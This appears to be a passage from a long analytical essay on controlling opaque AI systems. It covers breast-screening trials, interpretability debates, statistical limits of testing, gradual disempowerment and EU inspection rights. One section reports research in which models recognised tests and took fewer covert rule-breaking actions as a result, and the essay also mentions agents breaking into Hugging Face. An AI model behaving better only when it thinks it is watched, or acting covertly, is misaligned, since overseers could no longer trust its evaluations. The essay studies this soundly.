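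The trial set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support narrowly passed, because the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* may be due to chance.

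The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The two groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Unless the difference is due to chance, the other 65 would presumably have been found later or never have caused harm, yet each one raises the sensitivity figure. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the extra detections as a real benefit, because most of the cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should settle whether finding them was a benefit.

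Radiologists did 44% less screen reading, with no sign that women were worse off, and neither the hospitals nor the researchers had to explain the network's scores. Even on a cautious reading, this is strong evidence against a broad version of premise 3.

However, the MASAI trial tested radiologists and software together. At least one radiologist looked at every examination, so the results already include the effect of any automation bias. Jessie Gommers said in a statement that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Others want to delegate more to AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading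 by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme where two people read each examination, cutting human reading by more than half means that some examinations have no human reader, which MASAI didn't test.

The result also comes from one version of the software, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for version 1.7, but the two did equally well on interval cancers. The update was probably an improvement, but hospitals needed another test to find out. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a much larger trial began in England in November 2026 and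 should eventually include nearly 700,000 women.

### Are people any easier to inspect?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque systems hold machines to a standard people don't meet. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but no one can inspect the process in the judge's brain, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own motives. Courts accept the stated reasons anyway. So Zerilli and colleagues think a machine should only have to give similar reasons, such as which factors counted most and what change would have reversed the decision.

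Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises before attacking it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then people who want opaque AI to be more transparent are mistaken.

The second is weaker. A hospital with two equally dirty kitchens should clean both, and if one is much easier to clean, it should probably start there.

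The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that engineers can open up and redesign software in ways that no one can redesign a brain, so people are more responsible for how software decides and should by default demand more of it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor signalled that the nose was too high, and the flight software pushed it down. Knowing that the designers had let the software rely on a single sensor helps to prevent another crash, whereas an explanation in terms of reasons, such as that the software believed the aircraft was climbing too steeply, doesn't.

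The example is a good argument for inspecting designs, but it applies less to neural networks, because people had written, and could read, the rules this software followed.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no reasons to report. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity like

*x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

where the *x*'s are the colours of individual pixels. No one can restate that as a belief about dogs. Interpretability researchers have managed to put some of the internal values of language models into words, so this problem is a matter of degree, though a partial translation may leave out whatever mattered in a particular case. Zerilli has since written that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough to justify an automated decision, while accepting that some cases call for a deeper one.

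The comparison with people is more useful for thinking about control than about explanation. Hospitals control surgeons fairly well without inspecting their brains, by relying on training, exams, records, second opinions and the threat of dismissal.

Judging people by their performance works partly because people are familiar. An examiner who sees a surgeon handle ten operations well can make a decent guess about the eleventh, having known many other surgeons. Nobody has comparable experience with a new type of neural network, whose mistakes can be very unlike human ones. A model used in a thousand hospitals also has the same weakness in all of them, while weaknesses vary from surgeon to surgeon.

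Machines are easier to test than people. A researcher can give a lender's model the same application twice, changing only the postcode, and repeat this 10,000 times overnight. A loan officer given the same test would soon notice. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that opacity alone is no reason to prefer people, but the methods used to control people don't automatically work on machines.

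### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that engineers can often avoid the problem by building a model people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that a model must trade accuracy for interpretability.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the list of rules that minimises

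share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

The number *λ* sets the penalty for complexity. At *λ* = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. On data from a Florida county, CORELS produced a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The error rates of the two models were similar.

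The short model has other advantages. If the people who fill in the COMPAS form get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

The short model is also easier to challenge. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no previous offences, and a defence lawyer could object to that without an expert. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. So her best-known example gives little support to premise 2, the claim that even designers can't inspect these systems.

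Rudin is equally critical of attempts to explain an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, its account is wrong in the other 10%. Even when they agree, the second may rely on different factors. In American data, criminal history and age are correlated with race. A simple model can therefore imitate a complicated one by using race, even if the complicated one never does, and so give a defendant a false explanation.

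Critics of Rudin mostly dispute her claim about accuracy. Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at INSEAD business school, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black box algorithms are "by far the best" for accuracy in medical imaging. According to the article, the difference tends to be small on less complex data, with exceptions. Rudin's own view is fairly similar. Her evidence comes largely from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, but thinks engineers can build in some interpretability without losing that advantage.

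The two sides agree on a good deal. A court, lender or welfare agency that works from tabular data should probably use a readable model unless it can show that an opaque one is clearly better. Whether a readable model could match the network on mammograms is an open question, since MASAI compared the network with radiologists and not with a readable model. No one has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software.

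Rudin proposes two laws. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The other would only make organisations report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The second looks more practical, because it requires little of organisations and makes them try the alternative before they dismiss it.

### Explanations from accurate systems

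Tests and trials protect people on average, but someone whom a system has turned down may also want to know why. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to look after their own interests in institutions that have power over them. If an applicant knows why an employer's software rejected her, and not just how accurate the software is, she can correct an error in her file, gain a missing qualification or argue that the criterion is unfair.

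*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that even a reliable and fair system can reduce people's control over their own lives if its opacity hides the "salient pathways of affecting the algorithm's outcomes".

These arguments concern the applicant's control, not the lender's. Better testing by the lender doesn't give applicants more control, but they can gain some without seeing inside the network. The lender can vary an application until the answer changes, then tell the applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that the smallest change isn't the same for everyone, since one applicant may find it easiest to pay off debt and another to earn more. A lender could partly solve this by listing several changes that would work.

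How much explanation people are owed also depends on what they can do with it. A woman whose mammogram scores 7 can't improve the score by behaving differently, and a radiologist will look at the image anyway. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every medical AI tool that gives no explanation for its output.

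### How much a clean test record proves

London's position relies on testing, as does the argument that machines are easier to test than people. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that engineers test it *n* times without seeing a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Engineers can then ask how high *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

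*p* ≈ 3/*n*

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The last column of the table applies it to a service that people use 10 million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the tests can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
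| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Even 3,000 trials without a failure would be compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day, though the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does, since 10,000 clumsy emails would hardly matter but 10,000 wrong drug doses would be a catastrophe.

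The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of missing it. This is why regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

MASAI had an easier target because it compared the software with an existing alternative. AI-supported reading could have failures, as long as it was not much worse than reading by two radiologists. Even so, the comparison took more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, a scale of testing that few AI products get. The result was still consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the rise in cancers found at screening, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, was not quite statistically significant after the first 80,033 women.

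The trials must also be independent, and tests of language models often aren't. If engineers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 prompts. But if the model handles all versions of a question in much the same way, they have learned about as much as from 30 trials, so the upper bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

### When the tests stop resembling real use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Engineers usually can't check this in advance, and the assumption can fail because conditions change. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to detect the word "portable" on some images. The word referred to the type of X-ray machine, but it helped the network predict disease because hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move. So the network could score well in tests at the hospitals where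 it had trained and do worse at a hospital that used its machines differently. Epic's sepsis model likewise performed much worse in some hospitals than expected from the company's own figures.

Similar doubts apply to MASAI. According to The Telegraph India, Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told the news agency PTI that the Swedish results would be hard to repeat in India, where equipment and image quality vary enormously. He thinks a system would need testing on the machines Indian hospitals have.

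A small amount of unfamiliar use can matter more than everything the tests covered. Suppose that 3,000 clean trials represent ordinary use well, but that 2% of real uses are of a kind nobody thought to test, and that the system fails on a fifth of those. This adds

10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 40,000

failures a day, four times as many as the bound seemed to allow.

Users also adapt to a system. Publishers changed what they posted after Facebook changed its ranking formula, so a test on the old posts couldn't have predicted the effect. People who want a system to fail are a harder problem because they search for the inputs that break it. If one prompt in a million makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker has to find it only once and can then share it with anyone.

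Most worryingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the training cut the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and in one experimental training run the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Experiments showed that the awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement may have occurred only because the models recognised that they were being tested.

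The effect on the arithmetic depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose that it always behaves well when it does. Those tests then prove nothing about real use, and if it recognises a share *r* of them, the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

With 3,000 clean trials and *r* at 20.6%, the bound rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800. With *r* at 99%, only 30 useful trials remain, and the bound is 1 in 10. So the level that Apollo Research and OpenAI found would weaken the bound only slightly on its own. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave are probably easier for it to spot than routine ones, and they are the tests whose results engineers care about most.

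An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Inspecting a model's internals can make testing more reliable, since suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test has sometimes exposed bad behaviour.

### Where testing can replace inspection

Testing can substitute for understanding a system's inner workings when four conditions hold. If the task is narrow, a manageable number of tests can cover it. If the circumstances of use are stable, those tests stay representative. If errors are visible, people keep learning about the system as they use it. If the system is easy to withdraw, flaws the tests missed do limited harm.

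| System | Narrow task | Stable conditions | Visible errors | Easy withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI support in breast screening | Yes | Yes, until the software or the machines change | Yes, mostly within two years | Yes, while there are enough radiologists |
| A lender's scoring model | Yes | Until the economy changes | Only among approved loans | Yes, if staff can still assess loans |
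| A social media feed | Fairly | No, because users and publishers respond | Quickly for individuals, slowly for society | The software, yes, but its effects may remain |
| A general-purpose AI agent | No | No | Often not | So far, once someone notices a problem |

Controlling a system without understanding it depends on being able to see its errors, a condition that is easy to overlook. A lender finds out when an approved borrower fails to repay, but does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Its model could reject thousands of good customers and still have an excellent record. The lender could detect these errors by approving a small random share of the applicants the model rejects, though it would lose some money on them.

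Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. It is much more plausible for systems in the bottom row of the table, because people who can't inspect a system's internals have little basis for predicting what it will do in situations unlike any they have tested. Engineers need to both test and inspect those systems, but current inspection methods can find some problems and can't rule out others.

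Developers have some choice about which row a system belongs in. Suppose a company lets an agent read invoices and propose payments, a clerk can reverse any payment within a week, and suppliers complain when an amount is wrong. This agent nearly meets all four conditions, even if it runs on the same model as another agent that can write and run code anywhere on the company's network.

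## Can many small delegations add up to a loss of control?

A clerk who lets a program rank her files gives up little control, and her office can take it back the next day. Premises 4 and 5, that control is passing to AI systems and will be hard to take back, depend on what happens when thousands of offices, firms and households do the same thing for years.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. A tax office is partly algocratic if software chooses whom to audit, even if officials still send the letters.

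Danaher separates two complaints about such systems. One is that they collect people's data without consent, which is a matter of privacy. The other is that nobody affected can follow the reasons for a decision, and he thinks this is at least as serious. His argument is short:

1. Public decisions that bind people are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces both participation and understanding.
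3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve similar items together. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, and then plots a route for the worker who collects it. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find items without it. Danaher fears that governments will similarly adopt one system because it gives good results, come to defer to it, and then build others on top of it.

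He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, but not every detail. Secrecy, machine learning, and the layering of algorithms written by different teams make that understanding hard to get. Human review helps less than people hope, because reviewers can't second-guess decisions they can't follow, and because review is hard to add once opaque processes dominate a field. Giving every citizen an AI assistant might make things worse. The best chess of the time was played by teams of people and computers, and top-ranked players could handicap their teams by overruling the computer too often. Strong chess programs no longer need a human partner.

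This argument is about legitimacy, and a government can fully control a system that its citizens don't understand. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the rights violations that follow from it. That seems right. A Dutch parent who had received reasons and a fair appeal would have had much less to complain about, even if the risk model had been just as complex. Danaher gives good reasons to think that citizens can lose their say, but not that it passes to the software.

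### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says that people take on intellectual debt when they use an answer that works and leave the explanation for later. For instance, people take the wakefulness drug modafinil even though, according to its leaflet, its mechanism is unknown. Like financial debt, intellectual debt can be worth taking on, and people sometimes do find the explanation later. Zittrain was worried about the total debt, whereas defenders of unexplained drugs and models usually consider one product at a time.

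Zittrain compares it with technical debt, the problems that build up when engineers keep patching a system instead of redesigning it. In 2012 a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't post bail. The software involved no machine learning. Zittrain adds that engineers now embed machine learning models in larger ones and can forget they are there, while the data behind them goes out of date.

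An invented lender shows why the total matters. Its scoring model uses an income estimate from a second company's model, which in turn uses a job category from a third company's. The third company retrains its model and makes it more accurate overall, but the new version moves delivery drivers into a different category. The income estimates for drivers fall, and the lender starts to refuse them. Each company's own tests may look fine. With *n* models in use, the number of pairs that could affect each other is

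*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

which is 45 for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Most pairs never meet, but somebody has to know which ones do. Pharmacists have lists of drugs that interact badly, and nobody keeps an equivalent list for models. The flash crash was an interaction of this kind between programs that their owners could read, so unexplained models would presumably make such events harder to trace.

Single models also fail in odd ways when nobody has a theory of how they work. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image recogniser then labelled it guacamole with high confidence.

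The debt comparison supports a modest version of premise 5, because going back gets harder as more systems come to rely on an unexplained one. It doesn't show that going back becomes impossible. Zittrain notes that banks still process trillions of dollars with software written in COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. Banks such as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia have been able to replace it, but at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

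### Why institutions have needed people

Neither argument explains why people would fare badly under systems that work well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern economies, cultures and governments serve most people fairly well mainly because these institutions have needed people. People influence them deliberately by voting, buying and striking, but also just by being indispensable. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

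Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and payments for labour about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. A café opens where people want coffee and have wages to spend on it. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does the spending that guides what firms produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work, but AI may be able to do that work too. Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to acquire it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

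Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the absolute case, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which put a rough limit on the damage. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text entered later models' training data. Models from other companies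 could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, so it is weak evidence of danger, but it shows that a pattern can pass between models through public text.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and some of them may refuse. AI could generate the revenue, do the paperwork and run the surveillance, and it would not have the family ties to protesters that might lead an officer to refuse orders.

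The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens and tends to answer to them less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments keep most citizens fairly comfortable but give them little political power, which makes these countries better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state that stops needing its citizens' taxes has less reason to answer to them, but strong institutions can keep it accountable. Nobody has seen what happens when a state also stops needing its citizens as workers and soldiers.

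### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep each other in check, because influence can flow in any direction. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, for example, but companies can also use their profits to shape laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy in one system can also strain another. If the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. *Position* proposes that governments pass its tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people, but that tax too would make the treasury depend on AI.

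Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions perfectly. This could begin before full automation. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete at first with teams of people and AI, whose output could win in the market even if it reflects human values less well.

The formula for reshared posts also applies to this argument. Suppose that each loss of human influence in one system causes a further loss *g* times as large through its effects on the other systems. An initial loss of one unit then grows to 1 / (1 − *g*) units, which is 2 if *g* is 0.5 and 10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until something else stops them. Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that *g* is above zero. But their conclusion of an effectively irreversible loss requires *g* to stay close to or above 1 for a long time, and they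 have no measurements that show whether it would.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. It says that social media feeds have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. Experiments on real feeds support a much weaker claim. They found modest shifts in some opinions among X users and no detectable shifts among Facebook and Instagram users.

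### Two firms and their reviewers

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. An invented two-firm market shows how this could happen even if both firms would prefer to keep their human reviewers. The numbers are annual profits, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps human review | B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps human review** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
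| **A drops it** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its reviewers, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 7 by keeping them. A therefore gains by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which neither manager can fix alone and which arises even though neither is careless.

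Several things would change the result:

- **A fine.** Dropping review gains a firm at most 2, so any certain fine above 2 makes keeping it the better choice. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to be above 8.
- **Liability.** If firms must pay for the harm their unreviewed work does to others, and this costs them more than 2, the effect is the same as that of a fine.
- **A binding agreement.** Both firms would sign a contract to keep their reviewers, provided each could check on the other. Competition law might have to allow it.
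- **Demanding customers.** If buyers pay enough extra for reviewed work, there is no dilemma.

A rule also has to cover every competitor. If A's country imposes a fine of 3 and B's country doesn't, A keeps its reviewers and earns 7 while B earns 12. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think national limits on AI will mostly delay the problem unless countries coordinate. They also point out that the more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will work to get around it.

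The example makes cooperation look too easy, because the firms are harmed by their own mistakes and so have a reason to want an agreement. Suppose instead that the harm falls on workers or the public, so both firms earn 11 when both drop review. Then neither firm wants a rule, and only outsiders with enough political power can impose one. This is closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which those outsiders are losing their power.

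### What opacity adds

The two-firm example applies whether or not anyone understands the AI. A payroll program that any accountant can read still replaces payroll clerks. Oil is well understood, yet it has freed some governments from having to listen to taxpayers. If engineers solved interpretability, firms would still want cheaper labour, and the case for gradual disempowerment would be almost as strong. That case therefore supports premise 4 without relying on premises 2 and 3.

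Opacity would make the process harder to stop, for two reasons. People would take longer to notice it. Suppose that the two firms meet year after year, and each promises to keep its reviewers as long as the other does. Each counts next year's profit as worth *δ* times this year's. A firm that cheats earns 12 a year until its rival finds out *k* years later, and 8 a year after that. Honesty pays if

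10 ≥ 12 − 4*δ*ᵏ

or, more simply, if *δ*ᵏ is at least one half. With *δ* at 0.8, the agreement holds if cheating comes to light within three years and collapses if it takes four. A firm can easily cheat by having someone sign off work without reading it. If the AI's mistakes are hard to see as well, the rival may take years to find out.

Delegation would also be harder to reverse. To remove a system safely, people have to know what it does and what relies on it. They can usually work this out from readable software, with effort, but they have to infer a trained model's role from its behaviour, and the staff who did the job before may have left. Weizenbaum long ago raised this worry about programs that nobody dares to remove.

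### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios of gradual decline leave out most of what societies do when something threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse. He expects resistance to lower *g* in the formula. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today unions strike over AI, activists go on hunger strike, and some people try to poison the data that models learn from. The workers at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

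He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate. He therefore thinks a single "global and permanent" outcome is unlikely. He expects branches, reversals and perhaps violent conflict between people who live off AI and people who have lost their work to it.

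This criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about protest beyond suggesting that AI would help governments suppress it. But Jedlička overstates it, since they do discuss checks between institutions and explain why these might fail. His historical cases also weaken his argument. He concedes that the Luddites and their successors often had only a short-lived direct effect, and the machines spread anyway. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023, while the studios still needed them, but a strike would have far less force in an industry that no longer needed its workers. So resistance probably can change what happens, but it will be most effective early, when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

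Arvind Narayanan, who argued that feeds are simpler than people think, gives a more general reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay written with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. The essay compares AI to electricity. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however fast the models improve, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access. They expect much future work to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

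They would also dispute the profits in the two-firm table, since they think badly controlled AI is often bad for business. Suppose that when only one firm drops review, it loses customers to its careful rival and earns 9, while the rival earns 11. Then both firms keep their reviewers without any rule. These profits are realistic for products whose failures are quick and public, such as self-driving cars that crash. The dilemma in the original table is realistic for work whose faults surface late or never, such as code that nobody rereads or benefit decisions that nobody appeals.

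The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code in little more than a year, but software firms are unusually enthusiastic about AI, and most of the economy is moving more slowly. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, which matters a lot if Jedlička is right that they will, but it doesn't refute gradual disempowerment, which doesn't have to happen by any particular date.

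### Do owners hold the power?

In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), Alberto Garzón, a Spanish economist and former government minister, rejects the idea that people are losing control to machines. He writes that a minority has always had control and that everyone else is at its mercy. AI acts through infrastructure, permissions and objectives that somebody designed, so he holds the designers and owners responsible for what it does, much as one would for a bomb. He suspects that talk of runaway machines benefits the companies because a product that sounds powerful attracts investors. He proposes limiting the owners' power.

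Programmers choose what training rewards, but the trained model may pursue something else, so Garzón is wrong to say that all of an AI's internal objectives "are programmed in advance". OpenAI didn't program its agents to break into Hugging Face. Garzón is still right about responsibility, since OpenAI chose to run the test and failed to watch it closely enough.

Garzón is mostly right about who has control today. Companies and governments set the goals of every system in the welfare, medicine and social media cases, and they could switch them off. The future is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could supervise AI that does most of the economy's work, because there would be too much of it and it would move too fast. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Danaher considers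 the same objection about elites and answers that rule by a few programmers would not comfort anyone else.

The case of the two firms suggests a third possibility, in which each owner has complete control of a firm but both end up with a result that neither wanted. They lost control of that result to the competition between them, not to the software, and a government with the power to fine them could restore it. Premise 4 is therefore badly worded even on the gradual account, because most people may be losing control while in some markets nobody gains it.

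### Dependence and permanent loss

Modern cities depend completely on electricity, yet few people would say that humanity has ceded control to the grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a useful criterion for when delegation becomes a permanent loss of control. Handing over decisions is not a permanent loss as long as people keep effective decision rights, have a replacement for the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when there is no realistic way to restore human influence.

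The table turns this into signs that a statistician or an auditor could look for.

| | Signs of dependence | Signs of permanent loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Staff can't do the work if the system is down for a week | Nobody can do the work or teach it, and attempts to rebuild the skill fail |
| Replacement | There is one supplier, and switching would take years | Well-funded attempts to switch fail repeatedly |
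| Decision rights | Officials may override the system but rarely do | No official can override it, and no legislature or court can change that |
| Politics | A growing share of taxes comes from AI companies | Governments ignore elections, strikes and rulings about AI at no cost to themselves |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. These would track dependence well. Permanence is much harder to measure, because the only real test is to try to take control back.

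Dependence is most likely to become a permanent loss of control through the loss of skills. If a profession with 30-year careers gets no new entrants, about a third of its members will have left after ten years and all of them after thirty. Rebuilding it requires teachers, who are leaving too. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar process in government. Visible crises use up money and experts, so the offices that plan ahead shrink, and below some threshold they cost too much to restore. In the paper's simulations, institutions reach that point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose to model a world with far more capable AI, so they are not forecasts for any real government. The paper's proposal to protect the budgets of offices that plan ahead is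 sensible whatever the figures are.

The cases so far show dependence, and in some of them people are already pushing back. Australia's aged care assessors lost the right to override an algorithm, and within a few years the Ombudsman and a Senate committee were demanding that it be restored. The clearest change that didn't reverse was a smaller one. People who left X's ranked feed kept the opinions they had picked up there and still followed the accounts they had found. No government has put law and money behind returning a decision from AI to people and found that it couldn't, but few have tried at all. An agency could test how dependent it is by running without its main system for a week.

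## What can regulators, researchers and affected people inspect by law?

Outsiders have to find out what an AI system does before they can challenge it or return a decision to people. They usually need a legal right to that information, because companies and agencies rarely disclose much voluntarily. Such rights can overcome secrecy, which caused most of the gaps in X's published code and worsened several of the failures in welfare and medicine. But when a system is too complex for anyone to explain, no law can make a company hand over an explanation.

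The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in creating such rights. Each group gets a different view:

| Who is looking | Legal basis | What they may inspect | What stays closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone in the EU whom an automated system has turned down | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Their own data and how it led to the result | Usually the code, the weights and other people's data |
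| Someone refused credit in the US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons | How much each reason counted |
| A user of a large social media feed in the EU | Digital Services Act (DSA), Articles 27 and 38 | The main ranking criteria, and a feed without profiling | The values of the scoring weights |
| An approved researcher in the EU | DSA, Article 40 | Internal data about risks to society, perhaps including code | Anything the study doesn't need |
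| The European Commission, the EU's executive | AI Act, Article 92 | A general-purpose model's code, weights, internal computation and behaviour | Possibly, models that a company is still testing |

### A phone contract in Vienna

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a machine makes alone and that significantly affects them. The leading case on what affected people may see began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

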